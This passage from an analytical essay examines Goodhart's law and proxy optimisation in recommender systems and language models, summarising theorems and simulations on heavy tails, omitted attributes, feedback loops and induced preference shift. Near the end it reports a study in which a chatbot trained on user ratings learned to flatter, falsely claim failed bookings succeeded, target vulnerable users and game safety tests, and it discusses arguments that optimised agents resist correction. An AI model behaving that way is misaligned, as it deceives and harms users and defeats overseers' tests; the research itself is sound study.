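As a crude example, suppose value and error follow the same bell curves as before, but a logging fault adds 10 points to the measurement of one change in every 1,000. A change measured at +2 is still worth +1 on average. Without the fault, a change measured at +8 would be worth +4 on average. With it, nearly every change measured above +8 is a faulty one, and the average true value of these changes is about 0.1. A team that launches only changes measured above +8 therefore gains less per launch, on average, than a team that launches changes measured at +2. An alert analyst would investigate a reading of +8, but the theorem does not account for such checks.

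El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a case in which true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection tightens, average true value first rises, then drops steeply back to its level without selection. By their rule of thumb, a proxy whose correlation with the goal is 0.9 justifies keeping no fewer than roughly the best half of the options. Safely picking the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

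Those figures apply to one family of distributions. In another calculation, the goal also had a heavy tail, though lighter than the error's, and the harm appeared only when selection reached about one option in four million. When the goal has the heavier tail, the highest scorers are the best options. A company that picks the best of twenty variants is far from these limits, while a ranking system that picks a few posts from hundreds of millions is much closer.

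These results assume that error is independent of value. Without that assumption, knowing the tail of the error is not enough to predict the effect of selection. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which errors have light tails and average zero at every level of value, but the proxy is exact for very good and very bad options and noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling options, and selection again gains nothing in the limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mainly on poor options. Average value then falls towards its minimum as the cut-off rises, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the cut-off divides average value by 4 when the tail parameter is 3, and by 16 when the parameter is 5, which gives a lighter tail.

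There is little direct evidence about which case is realistic. Kwa and colleagues fed tens of thousands of texts to two reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. But other researchers had seen quality decline when they optimised hard against such models, which Kwa and colleagues attributed to dependence between error and value. A platform could run the same check on its own metrics. It would learn about the tail of M directly but the tail of X only indirectly, because it doesn't observe the true value of most posts.

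### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

In these models the gap between proxy and goal is a random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a gap that arises because the proxy leaves out some of the things people value. It describes the world by L numerical attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. A resource limit C(s) ≤ 0 restricts which combinations s are possible, and every attribute uses up some of the resource. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy that rises with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one, and the machine increases the proxy step by step towards its highest possible value.

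The paper's first theorem shows that if the process settles down, every ignored attribute ends at its floor, because any resource still spent on it could have raised the proxy. That need not be bad, since the gains may exceed the losses. The main theorem identifies when the losses exceed the gains. If, for every level of utility u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u is compact, then maximising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually brings utility down to any given level or below, however low, provided the ignored attributes can fall far enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails. Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

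Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement quality begin at 1 each, diversity and well-being begin at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0. If revenue and engagement quality move together, and diversity and well-being do too, optimisation proceeds as follows.

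| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, giving up a little diversity adds a lot of revenue. Past the midpoint, the trade does more harm than good, and between the last two rows the proxy gains 1 per cent while true value falls 12 per cent. Someone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement with diminishing returns, which is how a healthy project usually looks.

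Small changes to the example show how much the theorem depends on its assumptions. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below 3, the process ends at a true value of 18.8, better than where it began. Value can fall without bound only if the ignored attributes can get arbitrarily bad. If the limit instead applies to the plain sum of the attributes, each added point of revenue takes one point from another attribute at every stage, and true value stays at 16. The theorem therefore also requires exchange rates between attributes that worsen, through diminishing returns or rising costs.

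The result also assumes that the ignored attributes compete with the measured ones. A clearer picture might raise both watch time and satisfaction, but the model allows such joint gains only while part of the resource is unused. Competition seems a fair description of a feed, where one post takes another's place. Finally, the result assumes that the optimiser keeps going and that nobody changes the proxy, though companies do change their proxies, as YouTube did.

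### Limiting side effects and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy, which is to forbid the machine to alter any attribute that the proxy ignores. Every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true value. In the example, though, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no spare resources, so revenue and engagement quality stay at 1 each, and the remedy prevents all of the benefit along with the harm. It works better where there are spare resources. The greater difficulty is that someone has to hold constant the attributes that were too hard to measure. A guardrail metric is a partial version of this remedy because it protects only what the company can measure.

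The other remedy is to let the person inspect the world at regular intervals and then replace the proxy or switch the machine off. Inspections alone guarantee nothing, since the machine might wreck an ignored attribute for a negligible gain before the first one. A person who must plan for the worst case should switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces ignored attributes only as far as doing so increases the proxy.

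The person can then choose the proxy by comparing each attribute's "sensitivity", which is the extra utility from the attribute divided by the extra resource it uses. In the example, an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is the right one. The person keeps checking as the gap narrows and stops when all four attributes reach 5, where every sensitivity is 0.1. This is the best attainable state, with a true value of 20, and it is reached with a proxy that was harmful as a permanent target.

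This works only if the person sees the whole state, including well-being, and knows the value of increasing each attribute. Steps between inspections must be small, and the machine must not obstruct the updates. At Instagram's pace of more than 500 launches a year, the results of a slow survey of well-being could easily arrive after the best point has passed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state in general, but the proof relies on the demanding assumptions of both.

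### Impulses and considered preferences

Engagement measures what people do, and people sometimes do things they would rather not. The model of omitted attributes does not capture this defect. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps and kindly refills it. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, but it can observe only their behaviour.

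Each user in the model has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a forward-looking side, called system 2. Only system 2's preferences count as what the user really wants. While system 2 is interested, an item in the feed is worth v to it on average. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. Once system 2 has lost interest, the user continues only if the latest item appeals to system 1, which happens with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

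The part of a session that the user wants lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the unwanted remainder lasts p/(1 − p). Hence, for anyone who visits at all,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose W = 1, v = 3, q = 0.8 and p = 0. Sessions average 5 items and the benefit is 10. The company tests two changes. One makes the content hold people's interest for longer and raises q to 0.875, so sessions average 8 items and the benefit rises to 16. The other instead makes the content more moreish and raises p to 0.75. Sessions again average 8 items, but the benefit falls to 7. In an A/B test that measures session length, both changes produce a gain of 60 per cent, so the company cannot distinguish them by increasing the sample size.

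Retention, the slower metric many companies rely on, does not help much here. A user in the model visits whenever the expected benefit is above zero, so neither change affects visits. If the company keeps raising p, sessions lengthen to 15 items while the benefit falls to zero, and just beyond that point the user quits for good. Real users differ, so some would leave earlier and the company would get a gradual warning. They may also be worse than the model's users at predicting how a session will go, in which case they would keep coming back after they should have stopped.

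More engagement is not always a bad sign, even when it comes with more moreishness, because moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed differs from the best one, it must either be more moreish or hold interest for longer with less value per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video. If no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. Whether a ranking rule does harm may therefore depend on the catalogue it is applied to.

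Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use surveys to learn which situation they are in. A company could ask people how many items they had meant to watch. With the version that is harder to stop watching, they would report 5 but have watched 8, whereas with the better version the two figures would agree. The gap between the figures is a good diagnostic but a poor target, since users who never open the app have no regretted time. The model is limited because it draws all items from one unchanging distribution and leaves out the possibility that a feed changes what people want. People's considered preferences may also not always be right, since some people plan to watch lectures but are happier watching football.

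### Whether anyone can locate the turning point

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the heavy-tail results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They argue that every trained system departs from its developers' intent, because nobody can write the intent down exactly and because training with finite data and computing power never fully achieves even the written objective. Whether more optimisation helps or harms depends on the tails of this discrepancy. Nobody can measure those tails without a formula for the true goal, so nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. They consider such harm a plausible default for general-purpose AI if optimisation continues.

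They are right that the point cannot be located from the proxy alone, and the two changes with equal session lengths illustrate why. But people can know something about a goal without having a formula for it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) simulated small artificial decision problems, such as finding a route across a grid, in which they knew the true reward. They trained on proxies at various distances from it and gradually increased the optimisation pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. That figure describes their sample of toy problems and is not an estimate for real systems, but it counts against treating decline as inevitable.

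Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the decline. It requires an upper limit on how much the proxy and the true reward disagree, expressed as an angle between the two. The rule is conservative, and in their tests using it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average. A designer with a reliable limit can therefore stop safely without knowing where the turning point is. For a feed, someone would have to estimate the limit from surveys or long experiments. The earlier concern about tails applies to these estimates, because a survey of a thousand random posts will probably contain none of the one-in-a-million posts that heavy optimisation pushes to the top.

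Launching a system can also make an estimate wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user's tastes drift towards what the user has already seen. Before launch, the designers score 100,000 candidate algorithms with a test that is correct except that it greatly underestimates this drift. Test scores and real scores correlate strongly, at 0.8, yet the candidate with the best test score achieves a real score of 986, while the best candidate achieves 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about practice, but it shows that one wrong assumption about users can lead to a very poor choice among many candidates.

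The step from "unknown" to "harmful by default" is weaker. In the examples with dependent errors, light tails can remove the gain and lighter tails can speed the decline, although Maier and colleagues treat the relative thickness of the tails as the main factor in the outcome. With independent errors, the worst result in the cases of Kwa and colleagues and of El-Mhamdi and Hoang is that the benefit of selecting disappears. Value falls below its starting level only if error and value are linked unfavourably or the proxy draws resources from what it ignores. Both are plausible for a feed, but they need evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that these mechanisms do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always lowers true value.

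Another recent result pulls in both directions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a highly capable agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed objective about outcomes. They ask how much information about the designer's preferences the objective must contain if the agent is to stay above a safety threshold, and prove that

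bits required ≥ D / r

Here r is the greatest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, and D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of maximising an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01 and r is one in a million, then D is 2.3 and the requirement is 2.3 million bits, which is less data than a typical photograph contains. The bound becomes prohibitive only when acceptable outcomes are far rarer or far harder to reach. Marklund and colleagues think this is likely for advanced agents, whose designers might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes, each taking terabytes to describe.

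Their theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome, or one cluster of similar outcomes, doesn't help predict the value of the next. The task is easier for recommenders, since someone who regrets one clickbait video will probably regret another. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some default policies are better than others, then however little information the designer can convey, some proxy combined with sufficiently limited optimisation does better than the best policy chosen without information. This supports Maier and colleagues' call for a limit, but it doesn't provide a method for finding the right one.

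### From a worse outcome to lost control

Maier and colleagues go further and argue that continued optimisation is liable to end in irreversible loss of control. None of the theorems about proxies implies this, because a fall in true value is drift, which can occur without any loss of control. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive model, for example, the person can send the switch-off signal at every inspection.

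Maier and colleagues base their conclusion about irreversibility on additional premises about capable agents. They argue that such agents can pursue almost any goal better if they keep running and acquire resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Because human correction interferes with this, they argue, optimisation favours agents that resist it, and past some level of ability people can no longer contain them. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on instrumental convergence and cite critics who dispute that idea. Goodhart's law does not imply that correction fails, so it could hold even if that premise were false.

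An ordinary ranking model cannot prevent a rollback. For recommenders, the extra premise must therefore be that the people in charge cannot tell a better feed from a worse one, or cannot bear the cost of the better one. Kleinberg and colleagues show how a company that looks only at behaviour could fail to tell the difference, and how a survey might help. If users have acquired new habits in the meantime, a rollback may restore the software without undoing its effects. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that systems can change the environment they learn from, but leave this out of their main argument because they consider the research too preliminary.

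## Models and simulations of systems that change their users and data

Most proofs about proxies assume that the users and the catalogue stay fixed during optimisation, but a working recommender's feedback loop changes both. Researchers have studied this loop with equations and with simulated users. Both methods require an assumption about how people react to what they see, and much of the result follows from that assumption.

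### When retraining settles

Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant will probably default. The bank charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative, because they alter what they predict, and count recommendations among the examples. They write D(θ) for the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining then repeats a single step:

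θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average error on data from D(θ(now))

In a simple example, a video site predicts how many minutes a day its average user will watch and fills the feed to match. The actual average is then 10 + ε × the last prediction, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects viewing. Each retraining replaces the prediction with the latest average. If ε is 0.5 and the site starts by predicting 10, its next predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they settle at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If ε is 1.1 and the site starts at 10 again, the next predictions are 21, 33.1 and 46.4, and they reach 185 after ten retrainings and keep rising. Users can't watch more than 24 hours a day, so the linear relationship would eventually fail.

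Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The number γ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β limits how fast the slope of the error changes when the parameters or the data change. For squared error in the toy case, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε stays below 1. Retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions is missing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats this point. The error of a large neural network lacks the simple bowl shape that the theorem requires, so the theorem does not establish whether retraining a modern ranking model will converge.

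An engineer with three noisy rounds of data could easily mistake one case for the other. With ε at 0.9, the first three retrainings give 19, 27.1 and 34.4, which are not very different from the figures for 1.1, but only the series for 0.9 levels off, at 100.

A model's influence can also be hard to detect once its predictions have settled. The site's prediction of 20 minutes is exactly right, although half of that viewing is a response to the prediction. The model would pass an accuracy test, but the test could not show whether people were glad of the extra ten minutes.

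Nor is the stable model always the one with the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same formula can describe clicks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user's chance of clicking on sports videos is

0.60 + 0.25 × (forecast − 0.50)

Retraining settles where the forecast and the click rate are both about 63 per cent. A forecast of 70 per cent has the lowest squared error, although the user then clicks only 65 per cent of the time. The higher forecast moves the click rate further from 50 per cent, which makes clicks easier to predict, and this lowers the error by more than the five-point overestimate raises it. Ordinary retraining does not search for this lower error, but a method that compares forecasts by the errors that result from using them would find it.

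Some predictions are self-defeating because they prompt actions that prevent the predicted outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two hospital models. A high predicted risk of readmission leads to follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, whereas a prediction of death may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies. In the toy case, a self-defeating prediction has a negative ε. With ε at −1.1, the numbers swing more and more widely around 4.8.

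Including older data in retraining can sometimes reduce such swings. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on suitable combinations of current and older data converges in a wider class of problems than retraining on current data alone. Training on the average of the last two rounds makes the swinging example converge, but when ε is +1.1 it only slows the divergence. Whether older data help therefore depends on how people react, which the company has to find out by some other means.

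### Errors, creators and hidden loops

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning Systems*, follow the whole distribution of a model's errors from one round to the next. For a single predicted quantity, let f(x) be the density of errors of size x in the current round. Their main theorem applies if, in every round,

f(x) ≤ ψ × |g(ψx)|

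for some fixed function g and a number ψ that changes from round to round. If ψ grows without limit, all the errors gather at zero. If ψ shrinks to zero, they spread out without limit, which Veprikov and colleagues call error amplification. When ψ equals the number of the round, for example, errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 have one of 0.5 by the tenth round.

A model's errors can vanish because its predictions influence the outcomes. For example, buyers who trust a program that estimates house prices pay roughly what it suggests. The sales enter its training data, and its estimates grow more accurate because prices follow them. The theorem does not determine which way a given system will go, since that depends on how the predictions alter the data. Veprikov and colleagues suggest estimating ψ from the concentration of errors around zero, and their experiments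 on two synthetic data sets matched the theory. A company could plot the same quantity for its own models, but it would still need a group of people who never saw the predictions to tell whether a model had learned to predict behavior or had changed it.

A recommender also has creators to reckon with. De Pasquale and colleagues describe users, creators and the recommender as three connected systems, each with a hidden state and a visible output. For users, the equations are

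next state = f(current state, recommended items)

output = g(current state, recommended items)

where the state might include a person's opinions and the output their clicks. Creators respond to what gets promoted, often by moving towards sensational formats, so the catalogue changes along with the audience. Another loop runs through accuracy. A model that knows little about a small group of users recommends poorly to them, they engage less, and the next model has even less to learn from.

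On this account, an imbalance can return if engineers correct it once but leave the feedback loops in place. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore recommend aims that apply over a period of time. They also argue that even perfect predictions would leave some problems unsolved, because a tiny difference in score can put one creator at the top of the screen and another out of sight. Control is difficult because a platform records outputs such as clicks but has to guess at users' underlying states. Two groups of users who click alike today may react quite differently to the next change.

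### Users who become more alike

Feedback can do damage even if nobody's tastes change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, ten new items arrived and every user chose one item they had not chosen before. Users multiplied the appeal of the nth item in the list by n to the power −0.8, so an item in tenth place needed about six times the appeal of the top item to match it.

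In the simulation, Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one based on every user's true tastes. The four ranked items by overall popularity, by matching descriptions, by friends' choices, or by hidden traits inferred from past choices. In one version, they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds. In the other, they began training after 10 rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90. They averaged the results over ten runs.

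The researchers measured similarity by pairing each user with the one the recommender rated most similar, then dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two users with 50 items each and 20 in common would score 20 / 80 = 0.25. When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. With repeated retraining, the difference kept growing for every recommender except the random one, with no corresponding benefit to users. The users who benefited least had generally become most like the user they were paired with.

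The comparison between training once and training repeatedly is the valuable part of the study because it isolates the effect of the feedback loop. Some similarity is harmless, since people with similar tastes ought to choose similar things, so Chaney and colleagues subtract the amount that the ideal recommender produces. However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the simulated users. On average, they already know 98 per cent of an item's value to them, so a recommender can do little more than reorder the list. They must also choose something in every round, so dissatisfied users cannot leave. Chaney and colleagues report the same results with other reasonable penalties for a low place in the list. In a preliminary test, they also found that reweighting the logs could reduce the similarity and make users better off, so the loop's effects may be correctable even in their model.

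### Learners that gain by changing their users

The recommenders in that simulation were not rewarded for homogeneity. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can score better by changing their data. If a company scores a news recommender on how well it predicts clicks, the score rises when the predictions improve, but also when the readers become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learning method does not respond to it, and ask what might reveal it.

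One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but it lowers the next reward by a full point. A learner that considers only the current round should therefore always defect, which is the intended behaviour in this test. Cooperation is a sign that the learner is giving up immediate reward to improve its own future data. Simple learners defected as intended.

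Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and the program periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the reward for each move had not changed. Learners that happened to cooperate collected better rewards later, so the selection step favoured them. Another common method, Q-learning, had no outer loop and was set to ignore the future, but it still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It had learned from the coincidence that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago as well.

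The toy news recommender has the same structure. Showing an article raises a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike the top article come back less often. In 20 runs with 20 learners each, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. The outer loop caused extra change only once accuracy passed 60 per cent, and below that level it caused less change than ordinary training.

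Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shifts into the environment. The simulation therefore shows that a selection step can enlarge such shifts when they exist, but it is not evidence that articles affect people this way. The pattern depended on a fairly even mix of readers at the start and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

Companies also run an outer loop when they launch whichever version of a system has the better numbers. If one version makes its users easier to please during an A/B test, the test will count this as a gain, even if nobody on the team intended it. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive for learners to change their environment by moving them between copies of it, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the small tests but not in the news simulation. Swapping users between the versions of an A/B test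 would be a similar precaution, but the news result is a reason not to rely on it.

### Penalising preference shift

If a company cannot remove the incentive, it might try to predict a preference shift before launch and penalize the recommender for it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users whose tastes are represented as directions on a circle. All the users' tastes start near 130 degrees. The users tend to adopt whatever preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, an assumption borrowed from an economic theory of chosen preferences. The researchers made users' choices less random around 80 and 270 degrees than in neighbouring areas, so a recommender could get more engagement from users with those tastes.

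One study compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises engagement with the next choice, and a far-sighted one, which uses reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement over the whole interaction. Reinforcement learning tries actions and strengthens those that lead to more reward. Each recommender also had a version with a penalty for moving users away from two baselines: their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender.

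| Recommender | Engagement, by users' current preferences | Value by their original preferences | Value by the preferences a random feed would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one by gathering users in one region of the circle and showing them things they would have found worthless at the start. A company that recorded only engagement would have launched it. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less, so some of the shift happened without planning ahead.

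The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is 30 per cent for the far-sighted recommender, which few companies would accept willingly. The higher values in the last two columns are also less impressive than they look, because the penalty rewarded those quantities.

A real company cannot observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a network to infer them from the items that users had seen and chosen under earlier recommenders. The network's estimates correctly ranked the far-sighted recommender with the penalty above the harmful one without it. However, the estimated total for the harmful recommender across the three columns was too high, at 8.91 rather than 6.33. The method also assumes a rule for how people choose, and with real users nobody could check the estimates against their true preferences.

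The penalty for moving away from the random-feed baseline also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. It applies when good recommendations lead a person to discover astronomy, just as it does when a person discovers conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept this as a consequence of being cautious. They also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive to change people.

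### Clickbait, addiction and the planning horizon

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why neither a short nor a long optimization horizon is safe in general for recommenders. The earlier results might suggest that companies should keep horizons short, but this can favor clickbait, which gains clicks now and loses trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid that problem.

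A longer horizon has three effects. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It makes slow influence more worthwhile, because there is more time to make up for the initial loss. It also makes the system account for delayed losses, and only this effect works against clickbait. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender for which a longer horizon removes clickbait but makes addicting users a successful strategy.

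In a hypothetical example, good videos produce 10 units of engagement a week. Clickbait produces 14 in the first week and 5 in every later week, as viewers grow wary. A habit-forming feed produces only 7 a week for the first four weeks, while the habit develops, and 13 a week after that.

| Horizon | Good videos | Clickbait | Habit-forming feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| 4 weeks | 40 | 29 | 28 |
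| 12 weeks | 120 | 69 | 132 |

Good videos win at horizons from two to seven weeks, tie at eight and lose from nine onwards. A company that knew these figures could choose four weeks. But if the habit formed after one week and then earned 14, the habit-forming feed would already be ahead at two weeks, and good videos would not win at any horizon. Whether a safe horizon exists therefore depends on how fast users form habits and lose trust.

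Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can be in one of two states and never returns from the second. A system that maximises the person's ratings, as given at each moment, will move the person to the second state if the best long-run average reward is higher there than in the first and the system's horizon is long enough. In their example, Bob at first hates conspiracy videos and rates one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100, so the total is positive from the third video on. Bob's ratings are sincere throughout, so more accurate surveys of his satisfaction would not reveal a problem.

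They then compare eight rules about whose preferences should count, and find a weakness in every one. Judging by Bob's original preferences protects him in this example, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist, it would work to keep him one. Judging by his final preferences gives the system the greatest freedom to manipulate him. A stricter rule permits influence only if every version of Bob would like the result at least as well as having no system, which in this example rules out all influence.

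The examples are deliberately tiny, and they show what can go wrong, but not how often. They matter for the argument about repairs because the standard remedy for a bad short-term metric is a longer-term one. A company that replaces clicks with three-month retention may be correcting an error, or it may be giving its selection process enough time to reward systems for forming habits in users. The company cannot tell which from the retention figure alone.

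### Russell's claim about predictable users

These models help to assess Stuart Russell's claim that maximising clicks favours pushing users towards extreme, more predictable views. This can happen only if the items shown can change users' views and users click more after that change. Training, or the process of choosing between versions of the system, must also count those later clicks in the system's favour.

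Predictability helps such a system less than the claim implies. If a user clicks on half of everything, no ranking can raise that rate. If the same user came to click on 90 per cent of political videos and 10 per cent of the rest, a feed full of politics would raise it to 90 per cent. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but generates no clicks. The system benefits from a strong, steady interest that the catalogue can satisfy, and an interest in gardening might work as well as one in extreme content. The link between extreme views and predictable clicks is thus an empirical claim about people, and it could hold for politics but not for cookery.

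The simulations support the last of the three requirements best. Krueger and colleagues showed that an outer selection loop can reward a learner for changing its audience. Their learners gained directly from predictability because the test scored them on accuracy. In a simulation from a paper Russell co-wrote, which represented tastes as positions on a circle, a far-sighted recommender moved users to regions where their choices were less random. But the researchers had built those regions into the simulation, and a taste at 80 degrees on the circle is not extreme. Both simulations assume that people change in response to what they see, so neither is evidence that they do.

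There is much less evidence from deployed systems. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice had "yet to be measured". Two years later, Carroll and colleagues still treated it as an open question whether real recommenders based on reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term strategies. It is also unclear how many such recommenders there are. The 2022 paper mentions work by YouTube and Meta that brought significant gains in real use, but De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these methods were largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. This uncertainty weakens the claim as a description of typical recommenders, though repeated launches could still create some of the same pressure.

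A platform's audience could also become more extreme without any reader changing. If moderate readers leave because they dislike inflammatory articles, those who remain are more extreme on average, and their clicks may be easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues include both this effect and changes in readers' interests in their news model. To tell the two apart, a study would have to follow the same people, including those who left, and compare them with a randomly chosen group that used a different feed. It would have to measure both how extreme their views are and how predictable their choices are, because a rise in one does not establish a rise in the other.

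### Language models trained on simulated user feedback

Chatbots raise a similar problem that is easier to study, because another language model can play the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already undergone safety training. They repeatedly had it talk to simulated users, collected the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and trained the model on those ratings. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky choices and political opinions.

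Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned to please users in harmful ways. It encouraged self-destructive habits, played down the risks of things users were considering and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it often told the user that it had gone through. Users could not see the error when they rated the answer, so the false answer scored better than the honest one. This is close to the original worry about short-term metrics, since users would presumably have rated the answer differently a week later, after discovering the error at the airport.

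In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who rewarded harmful answers. Even when only 2 per cent did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them and gave them harmful answers, while it behaved properly with everybody else. Harmful answers to so few people would barely change an average over all users, so a company could run a large A/B test, see higher satisfaction and no general decline in quality, and launch the change.

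One attempted repair, adding safety examples during training, did little to reduce the chatbot's harmful behaviour but improved its scores on standard safety tests. Another, using a second language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, helped somewhat more, although in some cases the chatbot then learned subtler forms of manipulation. These results matter to the premise that people will come to choose repairs by metric, because a team relying on the standard tests could easily have picked a repair that improved the scores and left most of the problem in place.

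How far this result applies to real users depends on how the simulated users behave. Williams and colleagues concede that the ratings do not represent real feedback in every setting, and they call the set-up for advice about risky choices unrealistic. They argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones. That is reasonable, but the chatbot also had unusually clear clues, because the researchers had a language model write background descriptions that implied which users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and which were independent. Real people reveal such traits less clearly, though a service that remembers months of conversation may have more evidence of them.

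The finding about failed bookings depends less on these assumptions, because anyone can be misled about something they cannot see. Flattery has also appeared outside the laboratory. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had made the model excessively agreeable. The evidence for the targeting of vulnerable users comes only from the simulation, but a company could look for it by examining the conversations of its most dependent users separately.

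## Company experiments on short-term and long-term effects

A company with millions of users can measure how real people respond, rather than relying on the assumptions of a simulation's designers. These tests usually last a week or two. Occasionally a company runs one for months, and in several published cases the later result contradicted the earlier one.

### Bad search results and too many advertisements

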